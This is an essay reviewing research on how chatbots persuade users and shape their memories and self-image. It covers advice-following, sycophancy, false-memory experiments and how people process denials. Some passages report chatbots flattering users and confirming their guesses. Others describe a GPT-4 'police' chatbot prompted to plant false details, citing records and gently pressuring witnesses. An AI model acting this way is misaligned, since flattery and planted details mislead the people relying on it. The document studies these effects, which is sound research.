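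In a German experiment on investing, people followed a chatbot's advice about as readily when it was plainly wrong as when it was right. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, it reduced that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive to steer people, also influenced choices, but less.

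It is hard to know which of these cases a remark about the user most resembles. People are familiar with themselves, and someone who slept well and feels cheerful can dismiss "you seem exhausted" at once. But "burnt out" is partly a technical judgment about how tiredness, cynicism and poor work fit together. A user who knows these facts may still assume that the chatbot is better able to tell whether they amount to burnout. People give weight to devices said to read emotions for the same reason, because they assume the devices can detect something they can't.

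### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a common proposal, which is to tell people when a text comes from AI so that they will discount it. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favor of a policy such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the message raised support for the policy by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. It was about one point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could easily produce. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

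A label adds even less when people are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

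Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. An adviser who is trying to persuade will make the same case whether or not it is true, so people who learned of the chatbot's purpose were right to give its words less weight.

But in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was no less influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. This is possibly because people already expect banks to have interests and so learned little from the disclosure, whereas an order to conceal a goal sounds sinister. A general-purpose chatbot that comments on someone's mood seems to have nothing to gain, and few users will think of the company's interest in having them come back.

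Other studies have found that labelling text as AI-written can change how people judge it or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than those labelled as human-written. In another experiment, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

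These results conflict less than they seem to. Labelling a text as AI-written tends to lower people's opinion of its source, particularly when they might have expected a human writer, but it has much less effect on whether the text changes their minds. People's ratings of how persuasive a text is can also differ from its measured effect on their views. ChatGPT users already know they are talking to a machine, so any lower opinion they have of machine sources is already part of how they read a statement like "you seem burnt out."

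### Why agreement earns trust

People trust chatbots more when the chatbots agree with them. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, which took the user's side in half of the conversations. People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Maier and colleagues also found that the more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether or not the adviser was human.

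Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found the same for opinions on public questions. Their 1,000 British participants discussed topics such as space exploration and taxes on the rich. They rated models that shared their views as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive, but changed their own opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed. Part of that difference may be a statistical artifact, because people who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like movement toward the opposing view. Still, there is no sign that the models people found most persuasive changed their opinions the most.

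By Bayes' rule, agreement from a habitual flatterer should count for very little. If a chatbot endorses whatever a user hints at, it will say "you seem burnt out" as often to worried people who are well as to worried people who are burnt out. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the remark should not change a user's estimate of whether they are burnt out.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how such agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical user. The user forms a guess, h\*, from some initial evidence, d₀, and tells the chatbot. An honest source would reply with a new piece of evidence, d₁, drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic source instead picks a d₁ that fits the guess. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual:

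p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here p(h | d₀) is the user's belief in a hypothesis h before the reply, and p(d₁ | h) is how likely that reply would be if h were true and the source honest. Averaged over all the guesses users might make and all the replies they might get, belief in each hypothesis does not change, so users as a group learn nothing. Yet each user grows more certain of whatever they guessed first. This happens even without vanity or wishful thinking, because users mistakenly assume that the chatbot is reporting on the world.

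In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Of those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, though more people dropped out of this group, which may have raised its success rate a little. Of those who played with ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found it, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Similarly, a user who says "I think I might be burnt out" and gets back a list of matching symptoms may take the list as confirmation, although the chatbot could have produced an equally good list for a vitamin deficiency.

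Warnings about flattery seem to affect how much people trust a chatbot more than how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot, some of them under a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced trust. It did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, although the data leave room for a small benefit. People who saw the banner felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly through those feelings. If so, a user could trust a chatbot less and still see themselves differently after it tells them "you're not broken".

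### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is the largest test of what people do with a chatbot's personal advice. In this randomized trial of 2,302 British adults, most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was 77.7% when GPT-4o had personal information about them and 73.6% when it didn't. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's figure as up to 79%, presumably for the version of the chatbot whose advice people followed most.

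People were about as likely to follow advice on serious matters as advice on trivial ones. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestion. Yet people gained no measurable benefit from the advice. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same.

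In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice, so the personal conversations added only about 16 percentage points. People reported their own behavior, so demand effects may have raised both figures. The trial had no human adviser for comparison. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful advice, so the results don't show whether people would follow it. People can also follow a chatbot's advice without accepting its description of them, as when someone agrees to go to bed earlier but doesn't think they are burnt out.

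Maier and colleagues studied a decision involving real money and found no such influence. People planned to give an average of £25.80 to charity after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that ChatGPT suggested such modest donations. When the researchers had the model make the decision itself, it gave away the whole £97 all 20 times, but in conversation its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'. Its suggestions were apparently adjusted to the people it was advising, so even those who trusted it completely had little reason to change their plans.

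### When people discount machines

In many studies, people are reluctant to rely on machines. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often reflects how researchers set up their studies.

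MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes another review, of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, that tried to explain when the aversion appears. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task didn't require attention to them as an individual. They might accept a machine's stock forecast but want a human doctor to look at their skin, even if the machine is more accurate. By this account, people should be quite resistant to a chatbot's remarks about their state of mind.

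People often like a chatbot's advice even when they would rather ask a human. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns, in which participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than the columnists'. Most participants still said they would rather talk to a human about their own problems. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* mentions a similar result, in which people found chatbots' answers to moral questions more trustworthy than those of a *New York Times* ethics columnist.

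People therefore seem most averse to advice from software when researchers ask them in advance whom they would rather consult, particularly about something personal. They are less averse when they judge an actual answer, and less still when they are already talking with a chatbot that explains itself and agrees with them. Many of the older experiments also used software that gave a number or a recommendation and could not answer questions about it.

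Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who had already chosen to use chatbots for emotional support. These users trusted a chatbot more when they thought it kept their conversations private, adapted to them and seemed human. But trust didn't predict use for everyone. Older and poorer users relied on practical benefits, such as getting a reply at any hour, whether or not they trusted the chatbot. The survey can't establish cause and effect, but it suggests that people can use a chatbot, and so be exposed to what it says, without trusting it much.

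If people discount advice from machines because machines don't know them, they might give more weight to a chatbot that remembers past conversations. So far the effect looks modest. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, personal information raised advice-following by only four points. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Participants' sense of its competence and of their closeness to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. But the study lasted only five days, and a commercial chatbot can draw on months or years of material.

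Studies of aversion to AI typically ask people whether they would rather rely on AI or on a person. Users don't get to make that choice when a chatbot makes a remark they didn't ask for. Someone who would never ask a chatbot whether they are burnt out may still be told so while getting help with a spreadsheet, just after the chatbot has given them a correct answer about it.

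## How leading questions and false details alter memory

A user told "you seem burnt out" can check this by thinking back over the past few weeks, but the remark may already have affected their memory of those weeks. Psychologists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly with witnesses to crimes and accidents, and recently with chatbots asking the questions.

### How a question can plant a detail

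In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question said that the cars "smashed into each other" than when it said they "hit each other." A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, though there was none in the film.

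This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which false information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of later experiments followed the same procedure. People see an event, receive false information about it, and then try to recall what they saw. Participants have remembered a yield sign instead of a stop sign, or a brown jacket instead of a green one.

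A leading question often works by assuming the false detail instead of asking about it. *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions* describes an experiment in which researchers showed people a car accident, then asked some of them whether they had seen "a" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "the" broken headlight. False reports of a broken headlight rose from 7% with "a" to 18% with "the". The word "the" implies that there was a broken headlight and leaves open only whether the witness noticed it. If a chatbot asks "How long have you been running on empty?" and the user answers "since March, maybe", the user has accepted the description without considering whether it is true.

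False details are easier to plant when the original memory is weak, for example after a long time. Loftus and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who were short of sleep when they saw a crime formed more false memories of it. Losing sleep only between seeing the crime and receiving the false information did not have this effect. Someone who has slept badly for a month may therefore be more likely to be told "you seem burnt out" and less able to check whether it is true.

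### What happens to the original memory

A witness who sees a stop sign and then reads about a yield sign may later report a yield sign. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, lists three explanations. The false sign may have overwritten the true one in memory. Both memories may survive, with the false one easier to retrieve. Or the witness may remember both signs but think they saw the one they only read about. The witness may also remember the stop sign but say "yield" because they assume the researchers know better, which is a demand effect. Some people never noticed the stop sign, so they had no memory of it for the false detail to change.

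In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza found a way to test whether the original memory survives a false detail. People saw slides in which a man handled a hammer, and some later read that it was a screwdriver. Everyone was then asked whether the man had handled a hammer or a wrench. The misled people did about as well as the others, though they should have done worse if the false detail had erased their memory of the hammer.

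In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus (2026), showed participants a video of a car accident made in the game *Grand Theft Auto*. Participants later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which described the wrong traffic sign. The misled participants chose the correct sign less often than the others. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers instead of two, and had people bet points according to how confident they were, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so probably some, but not all, of the misled people in the usual experiments are just going along with the false statements.

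In a third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, presenting the misleading material before the accident. If people report a false detail because it is easier to retrieve, they might still report it when it comes first, but it can't overwrite or block a memory that doesn't exist yet. The effect vanished, which favors overwriting or blocking, although the researchers warn that the change of order may have affected the result in other ways. Blocking would also fit the hammer experiment, because leaving the screwdriver out of the test would remove what was blocking the memory of the hammer.

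Evidence from warnings also suggests that the original memory often survives, since a warning can't restore a memory that no longer exists. Loftus and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which people learned, after receiving false information, that some of it might be wrong. On average this cut the misinformation effect by nearly half, though in some experiments it did nothing and in others it removed the effect. A user who learns that a chatbot tells everybody they seem burnt out might likewise recover a more accurate picture of their month.

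### Yielding and shifting

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson studied why some people give in under police questioning, including innocent people who confess. Interrogative suggestibility is the extent to which a person comes to accept what an interviewer's questions imply and answers accordingly. His scale for measuring it gives separate scores for "yielding," which is going along with a leading question, and "shifting," which is changing an answer after criticism.

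The leading questions are fairly subtle. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* quotes one, "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" Biondi and colleagues explain that five of the 15 leading questions offer two alternatives that are both wrong.

*Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* outlines Gudjonsson and Noel Clark's theory behind the scale. According to the theory, people give a suggestible answer only if they are uncertain, trust the interviewer, and believe they ought to know the answer. Even then, they can resist by saying "I don't know." Chatbot users can easily meet all three conditions when discussing their own state of mind. They may trust the chatbot, be unsure whether they are burnt out, and feel that anyone should be able to say how they have been.

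Gudjonsson distinguishes suggestibility from compliance, which means going along with someone to please them or avoid conflict without privately agreeing. One way to tell them apart is to test memory again later. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to...*, asked 229 Italian adults to retell the story from the scale a week after the questioning, and counted the details that came from the leading questions. Nobody was pressing them for those details by then, so repeating them is better evidence of a changed memory than saying "yes" during the interview.

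In that study, people who thought they were prone to remembering things that never happened yielded more to leading questions and included more false details when they retold the story a week later. Their distrust of their memory was partly justified, since they also remembered less of the story. Earlier research on the scale found that people who answer "that wasn't in the story" are better protected against suggestion than those who answer "I don't know," who are more likely to give way after criticism.

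Biondi and colleagues review other groups who score high, including older people and people with lower intelligence test scores, high anxiety or low self-esteem. Anxious people with low self-esteem may also be more likely than most to tell a chatbot about their troubles, and so to receive remarks about them. But these tendencies are often weak. In the first study of the scale, the correlation between yielding and low confidence in one's answers was about 0.29, so confidence accounted for only about 8% of the variation in yielding.

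Loftus and colleagues doubt that some people are prone to false memories in general. In one experiment, people misled into remembering a Coke can as Pepsi were not especially prone to false memories of word lists or of things they had only imagined. Even people with extraordinary memories for their own lives accepted misinformation about as often as everyone else. Loftus and colleagues therefore question whether a high score on Gudjonsson's scale shows how suggestible someone was in a real police interview.

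The scale seems to work without an interviewer in the room. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) reports the same two components among 560 students who took it online. Yielding is probably the more relevant of the two to chatbots, because they agree with users far more often than they criticize them.

### The first chatbot witness experiment

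*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the first experiment on whether a conversation with a modern chatbot can create false memories. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a short game of Pac-Man, 50 of them answered a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. Another 50 answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and 50 more answered them from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. The researchers introduced both as police chatbots. The remaining 50, the control group, answered no questions at this stage.

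One misleading question was whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car," although the robbers had come on foot. After another break, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes." Any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. All but six people answered the follow-up questions again a week later.

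| Group | False details accepted at once | False details accepted after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, the GPT-4 group had over three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. (The 36.4% is a share of answers, not of people. On average, each person accepted 1.8 of the five details.)

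A week later the ratios had fallen to 1.8 and 1.3, because false memories had become more common in the control and survey groups. Chan and colleagues suggest that the false memories formed with the chatbot were more stable. But the follow-up questions may have been suggestive. For example, the researchers asked everyone whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and the control group had never heard of a tattoo before. If so, even a fairly neutral question can affect what people later believe, and "are you feeling burnt out?" might too.

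### What the chatbot's replies added

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as true. When someone accepted one, the chatbot told them their answer fitted the evidence, and usually elaborated. A person who agreed about the camera was told that it had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces, and that their attention to detail was "commendable." When another person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that their answer didn't match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that few people had noticed it. The person later reported seeing the tattoo. In Gudjonsson's terms, they had resisted the leading question and then shifted after criticism, even though the criticism was polite.

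These replies repeated the false detail, added others that fitted it, and claimed outside evidence for it. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The scripted chatbot produced more false memories than the survey, but the difference could easily be due to chance, which suggests that the chat window mattered little. The GPT-4 chatbot produced more false memories than the scripted one, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04).

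Believing a police system that cited records was also fairly reasonable. Some people may have concluded that there was a tattoo and answered "yes" without being able to picture it. Researchers who study false memories of whole events try to separate such beliefs from memories, and the distinction can change their results a great deal. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers led people to think they had committed a crime as teenagers. The original analysis found false memories in 70% of participants, while a later one with different criteria found false memories in 26% and false beliefs in another 43%. A court needs to know whether a witness remembers something or only believes it. The distinction may matter less for how people see themselves, since someone can believe they were miserable all spring without remembering any particular miserable afternoon.

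Chan and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group. But their confidence score apparently counted people without false memories as zero, so it partly measures how many people had false memories. The researchers had expected age, gender and education to affect susceptibility, but none of them clearly did, and neither did trust in the AI. People who had used chatbots less formed more false memories, but so did people who knew more about AI in general. The researchers tested so many factors that either result could be due to chance.

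### Conversations compared with summaries

The 2024 experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) added one. In this study, 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group only read the article. The others also read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with GPT-4o, and the AI was either honest or mixed false details with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about the original article, five of them about the false details.

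People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. The researchers write that it also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Since the honest chatbot did not have the same effect as the misleading one, the false details must have caused the difference, and they had more effect in conversation than in a written summary. The reason is less clear, but people may pay more attention when they have to reply, or a conversation may give a false detail more chances to come up.

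The misleading chatbot also made people less confident in their accurate memories. This did not happen in the 2024 experiment, so it may not be a general effect. If it is, it could make people more likely to accept the next suggestion, because those who distrust their memory are more easily influenced.

Both experiments are limited as evidence about everyday chatbots. The researchers told the AI to mislead people, whereas an ordinary chatbot that calls someone burnt out has no such instruction and may be right. The 2025 experiment tested memory only once, immediately after people read articles that meant little to them. Both experiments come from the MIT Media Lab, with Loftus as a co-author, and no other team appears to have repeated them.

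The closest independent evidence comes from written reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report damaged people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Having people look for errors as they read largely protected against these effects, as did showing them footage from an officer's body camera.

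### A chatbot that helped witnesses remember

A chatbot can also improve a witness's memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered questions about it from ChatCharlie, a chatbot modelled on the brief interview British police use at crime scenes. Another third answered similar questions from a person, and the rest answered none. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

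The ChatCharlie chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had first spoken to a person and 38 for those who had answered no early questions. The chatbot group did not make significantly more errors than the others. Dando and Adam also write that early questioning reduced the number of invented details, but their averages don't support this. The average was 0.9 per person in the chatbot group, 1.6 in the group that spoke to a person and 0.7 in the group without early questions.

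The benefit probably came from recalling the event while it was fresh, since a human interviewer helped about as much. ChatCharlie asked people what had happened and stored their answers. Unlike the GPT-4 chatbot, it did not tell them whether they were right or add details of its own. A chatbot that only asked "how was your week?" might similarly help a user remember the week.

Even neutral questions can distort a person's overall memory of events. Dando and Adam note that repeatedly recalling some details can sometimes make related ones harder to retrieve, though the evidence from witnesses is mixed. A user who tells a chatbot every evening what went wrong that day may remember the bad parts of the month well and forget some of the rest, even if the chatbot never says anything false.

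### From a video to a mood

People should be harder to mislead about their own lives than about a stranger's tattoo. *Self-delivered misinformation* mentions an experiment in which people answered a questionnaire about times they had broken social rules, and researchers then secretly changed some of their answers. Participants missed only about 10% of the changes, but people have missed more when the altered answers were ratings of their own symptoms.

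But personal importance does not always protect a memory. Loftus and colleagues describe military personnel who underwent a harsh 30-minute interrogation during training. False information they received afterwards led some to misidentify their interrogator. In other experiments, researchers have persuaded people that they got lost in a shopping mall as children, using convincing details supplied by a relative. Across eight pooled studies, such methods produced false memories in about 30% of people. Critics reply that some of these memories may contain real episodes, while defenders say that most memories, true or false, mix real details from different occasions. Researchers usually needed several interviews and a story from someone who had been there. A chatbot lacks that person's authority when it comments on a user's past week, although a record of what the user typed may give it some.

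Memories of moods could be easier to distort than memories of a robbery, because a description like "I was pretty low in March" is vaguer than a detail like a robber's tattoo. People also seem to reconstruct past feelings partly from what they think now. The psychologist Linda Levine asked supporters of Ross Perot how they felt when he withdrew from the 1992 US presidential race, and asked them after the election to recall those feelings. Their memories had shifted in line with changes in how they saw the withdrawal, even though nobody had planted a false detail. If a chatbot tells someone they were burnt out, they may see the past few months differently, and their memory of how those months felt could shift in the same way.

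This is plausible, but none of the chatbot experiments tested it. A test would need to compare how people later remembered their moods with a record made before the chatbot said anything, such as daily ratings. Users rarely have such a record, but they may have messages they sent to friends that month, before anyone suggested that they were burnt out.

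## How the mind handles a denied idea

"You seem burnt out" asserts something about the user, while "you're not broken" denies something. The denial looks safer, since a user who believes it should think better of themselves. But according to a popular idea, the mind skips the word "not," so telling people they aren't broken has much the same effect as telling them they are.

This idea combines three claims: that a denial brings the denied idea to mind, that people later misremember the denial as an assertion, and that it makes them believe the idea. Reading "there is no tiger in the kitchen" makes most people think of a tiger, but few will remember next week that there was one, and even fewer will believe it when they read the sentence. Psychologists have good evidence that denials can bring ideas to mind and some evidence that people misremember denials as assertions. The evidence that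 denials create beliefs is much weaker.

### Two theories of "not"

According to the schema-plus-tag model, a person who hears "Tom is not guilty" first thinks of Tom as guilty, which brings up related ideas such as crime and punishment. They then attach a mental tag meaning "not." They understand the sentence, but their memory stores the idea and the tag separately, so if they later forget the tag, they remember only "Tom is guilty."

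According to the fusion model, the person combines "not" and "guilty" into a single idea, "innocent," and thinks of things that go with innocence. Because "not" isn't stored as a separate tag that could be lost, a person who forgets the exact words will probably still remember that Tom was innocent.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) compared the theories in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*. Fifty-one Hebrew-speaking students read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person," each followed by a sentence about Tom's behavior, and pressed a key to say whether the behavior fitted the description. Students thinking of untidiness should be quick to see that losing his car keys fits, while students thinking of tidiness should be quick to see that neatly folded clothes don't. On average, the students were faster with behavior like the folded clothes, so they seem to have been thinking mainly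 of the denied trait. The researchers counted only correct answers, so the students had not misunderstood the descriptions.

A follow-up with 224 students tested whether it matters if a word has an obvious opposite. The researchers first asked other people to write down the opposites of various traits. For some traits, such as warm, more than 80% gave the same answer. For others, such as responsible or romantic, more than 80% either couldn't think of an opposite or just put "not" in front. ("Guilty" and "innocent" illustrate the theories but were not among the traits tested.)

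With "not warm," students were quicker to recognize cold behavior, as the fusion model predicts. With "not responsible," they were quicker to reject responsible behavior, as the schema-plus-tag model predicts. Mayo and her colleagues concluded that people use either method, depending on whether an opposite comes easily to mind.

The first experiment supported the schema-plus-tag model even though one of its traits, "tidy," has an obvious opposite, "messy." When the researchers sorted that experiment's traits in the same way, having an opposite made no clear difference. But they could classify only seven of the traits, so this is weak evidence against their conclusion.

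### Losing the "not"

In the follow-up, the students spent five minutes on a word puzzle and then took a surprise memory test. The researchers named each person, repeated the behaviors, and asked the students for the original description.

| Description | Meaning remembered | "Not" lost | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious opposite ("not warm") | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| No obvious opposite ("not responsible") | 62% | 38% | 0% |

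The 83% includes the 13% of answers that gave the opposite, such as "cold," which is the kind of harmless slip the fusion model predicts.

Some students had probably forgotten whether a description contained a "not" and guessed. But if they had guessed evenly, they would have added a "not" to "responsible" about as often as they dropped one from "not responsible." They added one only 6% of the time. Students also dropped the negation more often when the word "not" expressed it (45%, for traits without an obvious opposite) than when a red background marked the description as false (30%).

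The students had read a long series of descriptions of strangers, half of them negated, and such descriptions are much easier to mix up than a single remark about oneself. Hebrew may also have contributed, because it has no prefixes like "un-" or "dis-" to express a denied trait in one word. Mayo and colleagues suggest that this could make Hebrew speakers more likely to store the trait and the "not" separately.

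In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) looked for the same error over a longer period. They played Polish students a one-minute description of a house that included some objects and ruled out others, as in "there is a living room in the house, but there is no porch." Some students took a memory test almost immediately and others a week later. The table shows the share of objects the students said were in the house.

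| What the description said | Tested at once | Tested after a week |
|---|---|---|
| The house has it | 85% | 60% |
| The house doesn't have it | 28% | 50% |
| Nothing | 30% | 31% |

At first, denying an object did no harm. A week later, students were much more likely to "remember" an object if the description had ruled it out than if it had never mentioned it. They could answer only "present" or "not present," so students who remembered hearing about a porch but had no idea whether there was one would be expected to guess "present" 50% of the time.

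The effect also appeared in a small group of five- and six-year-olds after one day, and more weakly in adults who heard about a driver's actions. About half of those actions had a clear alternative. For example, a driver who didn't stop at a red light must have gone through it. Under the fusion model, a clear alternative should have protected people from the error, but it didn't fully do so.

Maciuszek and Polczyk point out that the effect may come from mentioning an object, not from denying it. They suggest comparing denials with sentences that only mention the object, such as one saying that the house would benefit from a fireplace. If mentioning something is enough, "you're not broken" would be no riskier than "do you ever feel broken?", but both would be riskier than not raising the subject.

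People also make this error with their own denials. Both papers describe an experiment by Klaus Fiedler and colleagues in which people watched a video of an apartment and correctly denied that it contained certain objects, such as a hat rack. Twenty minutes later, they were more likely to think they had seen an object they had denied than one nobody had asked about. A user who thinks "I'm not broken" in response to a chatbot could make the same mistake, though they can usually scroll up and check what the chatbot wrote.

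### Trying not to think of something

A denied idea might also stay in mind because people try to push it away. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. The students kept thinking of it. When the researchers then told them to think of white bears, the students did so more often than others who had not first tried to suppress the thought.

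Later research supports this rebound but suggests it is modest. In 2001 Jonathan Abramowitz, David Tolin and Gordon Street combined the results of 28 controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound after people stopped suppressing a thought. While people were still trying to suppress it, they generally did not think of it more than usual. A meta-analysis published in 2020 also found a rebound.

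Suppression can even help. In 2023 Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson reported an experiment in which 120 adults in 16 countries practiced suppressing either their fears or neutral thoughts for three days. The suppressed fears did not rebound, and they became less vivid and less upsetting.

The research on thought suppression applies more directly to "don't worry" or "try not to dwell on it," which are instructions to control one's thoughts, than to "you're not broken," which is not. A user upset by "you're not broken" might try to suppress the thought, but most have no reason to.

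### Headlines that question or deny

Wegner also studied how denials affect beliefs. In experiments published in 1981, he and his colleagues had participants read newspaper headlines and rate the people named in them. Some headlines made an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some turned it into a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?") and some denied it ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"). Others were neutral, such as one announcing that a man had arrived in the city.

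The questions left about as bad an impression as the accusations. The effect of denials is less clear. Maciuszek and Polczyk write that denials made people look worse than neutral headlines did. Mayo and colleagues describe the results more cautiously, saying that impressions after a denial did not differ reliably from those after either a neutral headline or an accusation. This leaves open whether denials did any damage. According to rumor researcher Kapferer's summary of the work on innuendo, it persuades people less than a direct accusation but still leaves a bad impression, even when the source has little credibility.

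The best evidence that a denial can increase belief comes from *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence*, a 1992 paper by Deborah Gruenfeld and Robert Wyer. Participants read statements that supposedly came from newspapers or reference books. When a statement denied something participants already thought was false, they came to believe the denied claim more strongly. When the denial came from a newspaper, belief rose almost as much as when the newspaper asserted the claim. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider the implications of what they were reading.

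Forgetting the "not" in a denial can't fully explain these results. Gruenfeld and Wyer also found that when a statement affirmed something people already believed, they became less sure of it, and an affirmation has no "not" to forget. Participants may instead have wondered why anyone would print something so obvious.

In *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*, a later study based on this work, people rated 24 newspaper statements, some of them about conspiracy theories. The effect of a statement again depended on how informative it was. But readers still found the official accounts of events more plausible than the conspiracy theories, so any doubts the statements raised were limited.

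### What an unprompted denial implies

People usually deny something only if somebody has suggested it or might think it. "The train was not late this morning" is natural to say about a train that is often late, so hearing it from a stranger suggests that the train often is. Weil, Schul and Mayo (2019), in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, give the example "honey is not made by butterflies," which implies that somebody thought it was.

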